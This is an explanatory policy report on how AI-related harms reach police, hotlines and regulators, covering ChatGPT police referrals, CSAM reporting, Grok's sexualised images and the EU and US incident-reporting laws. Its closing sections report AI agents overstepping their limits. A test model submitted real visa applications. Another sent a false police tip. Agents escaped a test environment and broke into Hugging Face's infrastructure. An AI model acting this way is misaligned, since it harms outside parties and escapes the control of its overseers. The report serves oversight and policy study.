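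OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and employees then reviewed it. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees looked at the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The source here for the Journal's reporting is *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs against OpenAI, including the Raines.

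OpenAI confirmed that it had considered referring the shooter's account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

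The RCMP, which would have received any report from OpenAI, already had information that the company lacked. Officers had been to the family's home several times over concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and she had been taken for psychiatric assessment more than once. About two years before the attack, officers had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner.

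We can't know whether a report to police in June would have prevented the shooting. The attack came eight months after the ban, and officers who looked into a report might have found no grounds to act. But neither OpenAI nor the police could properly judge the danger from their own records. OpenAI looked for signs of an imminent attack only in conversations, without knowing about the police visits or the guns.

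The ban also did not stop her from using ChatGPT. O'Leary admitted that OpenAI discovered a second account only after police had named the attacker publicly, even though the company had a system for detecting banned users who return. OpenAI could find the account once it had her name, which came from the investigation of the killings.

OpenAI had already begun to revise its referral rules with mental health and law enforcement experts, and it no longer required a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before making a referral. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

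Victims, their families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the attacker's chat logs, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, citing the police investigation and Canadian and US privacy law. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy and that the press had already published many of the conversations. She set the release for 8 December but withheld material about weapons and explosives.

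The province's privacy commissioner has had less success in getting records. In October, OpenAI contested the commissioner's demand for documents about the attack (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

### When a developer should call the police

A Florida case shows how a referral can work. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT about a former girlfriend and eventually described plans to kill her. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. This account comes from IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage.

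Officers visited the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from the man, which showed that he had also made threats outside the chatbot. Police arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, in exchange for eight years' probation and no prison sentence. He had told ChatGPT that he owned several guns, but his lawyer said he had none (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

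Police received logs of his messages but not of ChatGPT's replies. The logs were good evidence of a threat, but police could not use them to determine whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged him.

The case for warning the police is strongest when a user names a victim who doesn't know about the danger. In many places, doctors and therapists are already required or allowed to break confidentiality in such cases. But a therapist knows the patient, while a company reviewer may have only a transcript, which could record a serious plan, a short story or an angry person's fantasy.

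Serious attacks are also so rare that even an accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 800 million users are planning one in a given week, and a company's software and reviewers together catch 90 of them. If they wrongly flag one in 100,000 of the other users, they will also refer about 8,000 harmless people to the police. Only about 1% of the referrals would be correct. Police would have trouble spotting the real cases, and armed officers could visit thousands of people because of something they had typed in private.

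Alerting the police could put people in danger, especially those in a mental health crisis. It could also discourage others from admitting violent or suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, or to people the chatbot might have persuaded them to talk to. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Alerting a trusted contact whom the user has chosen in advance would be less intrusive, but it would not help someone whose relatives are part of the problem.

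OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). We don't know how many referrals led police to a real threat or to somebody harmless. OpenAI may not know either unless the police tell it. The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026). That report would be more useful if it included those outcomes.

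Other developers also have to decide when to report conversations to police. Anthropic reported two Claude conversations within six weeks in 2026, one of which allegedly contained a threat against the company's chief executive. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, criticises the company for having no published threshold for such reports. A published threshold would let users know when a conversation might stop being private. It could also show a few dangerous people what to avoid typing, but a general description would reveal much less than a detector's exact rules.

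### California's count of crisis referrals

California has required some public reporting on suicide risk. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers *companion chatbots*, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those used only for customer service. Since January 2026, operators must have a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

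From July 2027, operators must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report containing no personal information. The report must state how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because the law does not require companies to report how many people used the chatbot. One company might report more referrals than another because its detector is more sensitive, or because it shows the same person a helpline number ten times. A company could make its product look safer by detecting fewer people in crisis.

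The count leaves out what happened after each referral. If OpenAI's account is correct, Adam Raine's case would have added more than 100 referrals to the count, which would not have recorded his death. To learn whether the referrals work, California would need to compare them with evidence from crisis lines, hospitals or coroners. Crisis lines could start by asking callers whether a chatbot had suggested they call, which would not require a transcript.

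## AI-made abuse images found by platforms and hotlines

Stable Diffusion and several other image models are open-weight, so people can remove their safeguards and run them on home computers. Unlike OpenAI, which can search its logs when a court asks about a conversation, the developer has no logs of this use. It also can't take the copies back.

An AI-made abuse image may be discovered only when somebody shares it. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. According to prosecutors, Instagram had reported his account for distributing some of them, and police found many more on his laptop.

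Developers that run models on their own servers can see more. According to TechStory, OpenAI filed 75,027 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same period of 2024. More users, new features and better detection could each explain part of the rise.

Other evidence comes from victims and from *hotlines*, organisations that take reports of illegal images and try to have them removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the largest reporting system. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse images in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation recorded a 26,385% rise in AI-made abuse videos in 2025, according to HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as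 global reports surge*. The foundation had found 13 in 2024, so the 2025 total was about 3,440. Hotlines count what people report and what their own analysts find, which may be a small part of what exists.

### Why new images get past matching

Platforms find abuse images mainly by comparing uploads with a list of known images, running classifiers that estimate whether a new image shows abuse, and responding to reports from users.

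Matching relies on *hashes*, short codes that software computes from a file. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A newly generated image's hash is not on the list until somebody finds and reports the image and an analyst adds the hash. Classifiers can flag the image sooner, but they make mistakes. Users can report only what they see, and people who trade such images in private are unlikely to report them.

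New images also slow down the people who receive reports. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique. Software recognises the repeats, so staff can concentrate on new images, which may show a child who is being abused now. A generated image looks like one of these, so investigators could spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as fake.

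The reporting company is often in a better position to know that an image is AI-made, especially if its own model produced it. Since October 2023, NCMEC's form has let companies mark a file as AI-generated. Companies marked about 11,000 files up to the end of 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated files.

### How a report reaches the police

NCMEC's reporting system is called the CyberTipline. A company's report goes through these steps:

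1. *Awareness.* A company learns of suspected child sexual abuse material, of somebody enticing a child into sexual acts, or of child sex trafficking. The last two became reportable under the REPORT Act of 2024, as Axios' *Blackburn presses Big Tech on REPORT Act compliance* (2025) explains. US law does not require companies to search for any of this, so the duty has a notice trigger, like the one for car crashes.
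2. *Report.* The company must tell the CyberTipline.
3. *Triage.* NCMEC's software recognises files it has received before. Staff label new ones and try to work out where the child or the offender is.
4. *Classification.* If the report contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, the image and a possible location, NCMEC calls it a "referral". If it contains too little, or the image is a viral one that many people have reported, NCMEC calls it "informational".
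5. *Investigation.* Police in the right place decide whether to pursue it. More than three-quarters of reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but only about 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent over 75% of the total. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of that year's reports, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

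| Year | All reports | Reports tagged as involving generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 67,000 |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | 1.5 million at first, later revised to more than 400,000 |

Neither column is a good measure of abuse, and the two changed for different reasons. The total fell in 2024 partly because NCMEC began to let companies bundle reports of the same viral image, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. Legal changes can also increase the number of reports. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year they were required to report it, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

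### A million reports from one scan

Most of the original 1.5 million came from Amazon, which was checking data from the public web before training its AI models on it. Developers had good reason to check, because in 2023 Thiel, a Stanford researcher, found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B. Developers had used this public collection of links to pictures to train image generators.

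Amazon's software flagged 1,098,047 files in 2025, which the company removed and reported to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that people had since reviewed the files and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The other 99.6% were false alarms, and Amazon retracted those reports. It had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

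Police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports because none identified a suspect or a location. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had designed its systems not to keep information about the content or any associated user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, according to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. A file from a web crawl has no user account attached, so Amazon could not have named a suspect in most cases. But it could often have supplied the web address, which NCMEC could have used to get the image taken down. Amazon has now supplied the addresses it had for the confirmed files.

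The reports also misled the public. The AI tag meant only that a report had some connection with AI. About 380,000 of the nearly half a million tagged reports in early 2025 came from Amazon, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes how journalists took the surge in reports as evidence of a flood of such images.

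The retraction changes both columns of the table. Without the false alarms, the CyberTipline would have received about 20.3 million reports in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, and AI-tagged reports would have risen about sixfold instead of 22-fold.

A sixfold rise is still large, but the revised figure is also hard to interpret. More than 200,000 of the remaining reports do not show how anyone used AI. About 145,000 more involve users who uploaded an existing abuse file to an AI tool without a text prompt, so their intent may be unclear. About 30,000 describe attempts to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt, and about 7,000 describe users who had made or possessed such images.

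X.AI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sent more than 135,000 reports in 2025. If NCMEC tagged all of them as AI-related, X.AI alone accounts for about a third of the revised total. As with Tesla's crash reports, the high count may partly reflect thorough detection.

### What Stanford found in 2024, and what has changed

The CyberTipline already had problems before Amazon's reports arrived. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues interviewed 66 people from technology companies, NCMEC, police forces and other organisations. Police told them they had more reports than they could investigate and no reliable way to choose among them. Two reports could look equally serious even when only one would lead police to a child in danger.

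The Stanford researchers traced this to several causes. Many companies left important details out of their reports, often because they had put too little engineering work into their reporting tools. People also share some abuse images as jokes or out of outrage. Companies could mark these as likely memes but often did not, so police received them with nothing to set them apart from other reports.

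The US Constitution's limits on searches made sorting reports even harder. Some courts treat NCMEC as part of the government, so its staff generally won't open a file unless the company states that an employee has already viewed it. Without that statement, police may also need a warrant. When software reports an image that nobody at the company has viewed, the people who must judge its urgency may therefore be unable to see it.

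Grossman and colleagues recommended that companies assign more staff and engineers to reporting, and that NCMEC improve its software, particularly for linking related reports. They asked Congress to give NCMEC enough funding to compete for technical staff. They expected AI-made images to increase the workload.

Congress passed the REPORT Act soon afterwards. It requires companies to keep the material connected to a report for a year instead of 90 days, which gives police more time to get to it. But it also widened the list of reportable crimes, which increased the number of reports.

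Report quality was still poor in 2025. More than one in ten company reports lacked the information needed to show where the offence took place. Police gave feedback on some of Snapchat's reports and judged over 80% of those unusable. TikTok routinely sent material unrelated to child exploitation, and when NCMEC complained, the company reportedly said it was busy with other priorities.

More than 90% of X.AI's reports were at first unusable because they contained so little information about the user. Fernández (2026), a government affairs executive at X.AI, told the Senate committee that the company had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information by 10 January 2026. Fernández describes a prompt response to NCMEC's feedback, but NCMEC says nothing changed until it had met X.AI's staff and then taken the problem to X Corp, the company behind the social network X.

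Pressure from the Senate seems to have helped. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, all eight companies under inquiry had made improvements by August 2026. Those companies had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. People at Amazon now check files from the public web before the company reports them. X.AI includes the user's prompt where there is one, which can show police whether somebody was trying to make an abuse image. The evidence of improvement so far mostly concerns what the reports contain. A count of the reports that led police to a child or an offender would be more useful.

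### Counting Grok's images

X.AI, usually written xAI, also owned X when Grok began to flood the network with sexualised images in late December 2025. Users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. One business therefore had the prompts, the images, the number of views and the victims' complaints. Yet the best-known estimates came from outsiders who collected public posts:

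- Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, gathered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January. A Google AI model described each one, and a manual check of 100 gave similar results. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through that group and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young.
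- Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used figures from an analytics company to establish that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Two AI models examined 525,000 of them, one looking for women and the other for sexual content, and the journalists checked a selection. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
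- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million.

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure, while CCDH included men and children. CCDH also counted anyone in swimwear, which would presumably include a picture Elon Musk shared of himself in a bikini. None of the researchers could tell from the images alone whether the people shown had consented. Bouchaud's data provide some evidence about consent. In a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, most were replies, and in 97.5% of the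 replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This evidence is indirect because only about a quarter or more of the mentions asked for an image.

The estimate for children is much less certain than the overall figure. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, which gives:

*101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000*

Because the estimate rests on only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH classified every image correctly. Even the lowest plausible number would be shocking for 11 days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

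All three counts cover only what Grok posted on X. People could make more explicit images in private on Grok's own website and app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from the app. The foundation's analysts found them on a dark web forum whose members said they had used Grok. A hotline can confirm what an image shows but may have to rely on users' claims about which tool made it, whereas xAI could check its own records.

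### How X and regulators responded

On 8 January X restricted image-making through Grok's public account to paying users. A week later it said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothing. By 13–14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse*. This quick fall suggests that X could have prevented much of the harm. Removal was slower, and 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

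X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but one of its earlier risk reports had rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own two weeks later (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Neither had reached a decision on Grok by early December, though Ofcom was by then deciding whether X had broken the law. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News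 International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could demand information from X but could not investigate the separate Grok service over illegal images it generated, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover such generation. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will achieve much if the EU does not enforce the rules it already has.

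### What researchers can ask platforms for

The outsiders who counted Grok's images could not see how many requests Grok had refused, how many people had viewed each picture or how quickly X had answered complaints. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request such records from online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

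There are two kinds of access. For public data, such as posts and view counts, researchers can go straight to the platform, and those at non-profit organisations qualify as well as academics. Non-public data requires more vetting:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The final decision lies with the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which for X is Ireland.
2. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who is paying and can keep the data secure. The project must study risks to society in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well platforms reduce them. It must ask for no more data than it needs, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge.
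3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
5. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

This second route opened on 29 October 2025, two months before the surge of Grok images, so researchers had little chance of using it to study the images as they spread. So far, they seem to have obtained mainly public data under Article 40, through tools such as Meta's Content Library.

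Even public data has been hard to get from X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images, a problem that went well beyond Grok, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*. Researchers who collect data without permission take a legal risk. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its use of X data to study hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending when CCDH published its Grok estimate. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed measures to remedy violations behind the fine, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Researchers will benefit only if the measures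 cover data access and X applies them.

Platforms have legitimate reasons to be cautious about sharing data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a political consultancy obtained it. Detailed records of what a filter blocks could help people evade the filter. Even a careful researcher could harm victims by spreading copies of abuse images, and possessing the images is usually a crime.

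Researchers could answer many useful questions without seeing the images. X could give them dates, the number of refused requests, view counts and removal times. It could also let them analyse more sensitive records on a secure system that blocks downloads. Prompts would need particular care, because they can contain a victim's name.

Researchers' access to any of Grok's records may depend on how the EU defines X's service. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed Grok's risks. If the Commission agrees, X will find it harder to argue that a researcher's request doesn't cover Grok's records.

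## What AI laws require developers and deployers to report

The dispute over Grok's records falls under a law on online platforms, but AI laws also require some companies to report certain harms without being asked. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The European and American laws place most of the reporting duty on developers, who often know the least about what happened.

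### From deployer to regulator in the EU

The EU's AI Act has its most detailed reporting rules for *high-risk* systems. Some of these perform tasks that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants or helping police to assess evidence. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. When such a system goes wrong, the duties arise in this order:

1. *Monitoring by the deployer.* Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe. It must also keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months.
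2. *Warning.* If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the national regulator, and stop using the system.
3. *Serious incident.* If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the regulator and any importer or distributor. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report.
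4. *Monitoring by the provider.* Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.
5. *Report.* Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened, as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did.

The outer limit for that report depends on what happened:

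| Serious incident | Days after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread breach of the law | 2 |
| Death | 10 |
| Anything else | 15 |

The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, disrupted infrastructure, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). The word "indirectly" matters because AI systems often cause harm through a person who believes them. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the other terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

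In principle, this sequence connects the people who see harm with the company that can fix the product. Its main weakness is Article 72, which refers to data that deployers "may" provide. A hospital must report a serious incident it identifies, but it has no general duty to send the developer its patients' outcomes. If Epic's sepsis model came under these rules, hospitals could still refuse to share their charts with Epic.

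The duty to warn does not depend on an injury, so it could cover faults that show up only across many patients. An audit like the University of Michigan's might give a hospital reason to think an alarm was unsafe. But a hospital that had never compared the alarm with its charts would have no such reason, and one that did might have to switch the alarm off. The hospital's duty to monitor also follows the provider's instructions, so the provider strongly influences how closely its customers monitor the alarm.

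Six months is a short time to keep logs, because a cancer that a screening tool missed could take years to produce symptoms. By then, the hospital may have deleted the record of what the tool showed.

The Act also exempts the "sensitive operational data" of police forces from the deployer's duties to inform and the provider's monitoring. A wrongful arrest based on a false facial recognition match might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the police could still withhold the details the software's maker needs to find out why the match was wrong.

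Under Article 73, as under the US rule on driver-assistance crashes, the duty to report begins when someone learns of the incident, but the wording leaves some doubt about whose knowledge counts. The 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. Suppose a hospital recognises a serious incident on 1 March but does not tell the provider until 12 March. The provider's report is due by 27 March if the 15 days run from its own knowledge, but by 16 March if they run from the hospital's.

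### What applies in December 2026

Most of this sequence does not apply yet. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that most duties for the listed high-risk uses, including deployers' duties, now start on 2 December 2027. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says those for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

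Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the deployers' duties, and that chapter was originally due to apply from August 2026. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems. Providers therefore probably have little to report under either article before December 2027.

The Commission released draft guidance on Article 73 for comment in September 2025. The draft defines serious incidents and includes a reporting form, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reports that its stated aims include early warning for authorities and prompt corrective action. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that the draft assumes a single failure by one system, with a simple causal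 chain leading to harm. It warns that harm could also build up as several AI systems interact, and that no single provider may recognise its own part.

One reporting duty already applies in full. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. The duty began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

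Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example. The code also suggests that developers look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and incident databases, and that they tell users and other companies how to report problems. These suggestions reflect the fact that other people hold much of the evidence, but the code does not require those people to share it.

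### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier* models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million face further duties, such as publishing how they assess catastrophic risks, and fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

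A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and does harm. The law means a single event in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or evading control.
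- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

SB 53 does not require deployers to report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public, so a hospital, a relative or a company attacked by an AI agent could use the same channel as developers. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Public reports must also concern one of the four kinds of incident, which excludes nearly everything that the families and patients in earlier cases could have described.

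The public will learn little from the developers' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. New York has created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the RAISE Act, and reports to DIGIT will also be exempt from public records requests.

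A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner once a developer has it, but doesn't help with incidents the developer never discovers. Even when a developer does discover an incident, most of the delay can come before discovery. A model from Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Even if the tip had been reportable, a 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have removed only the last few days of the delay. The police had received the tip in July, but they would have needed some reason to connect it with an AI company's tests.

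### The federal system is still voluntary

No general US federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella describe several narrower rules that can apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. Regulators of products such as cars and medical devices have their own rules. A company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may not have to report it under any of these rules.

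In September 2026, several leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits but is not legally binding. President Trump also set up a task force that autumn, the Super Intelligence Force. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

The task force's first action followed another Anthropic disclosure. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

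The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, beginning a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael has since said that the government could use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, as The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports. Companies could therefore feel pressure to take part even in a voluntary system.

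The day after the meeting, the standards agency NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A *control near miss* stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did and look for the root cause before restarting the system.

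Companies have good reason to hesitate over such reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That limit would not stop private lawsuits, so companies would still have some reason not to report.

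### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, reached the open internet and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation.

This event differed from most of the harms that developers miss because it happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents. OpenAI was therefore well placed to have detailed records of what the agents did, and Hugging Face had the evidence of how they affected its systems. This should be one of the easiest kinds of case for AI incident laws to handle.

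OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required it to. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that the exclusion leaves a gap for unreleased models, however dangerous they are.

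The other doubt is whether the harm made the break-in a serious incident. Nobody died or was injured, and Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably did not fit the other categories either. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

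The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI had volunteered were not enough. By the end of August it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The EU's law gave officials a way to demand more information, which they could use because they already knew about the incidents.

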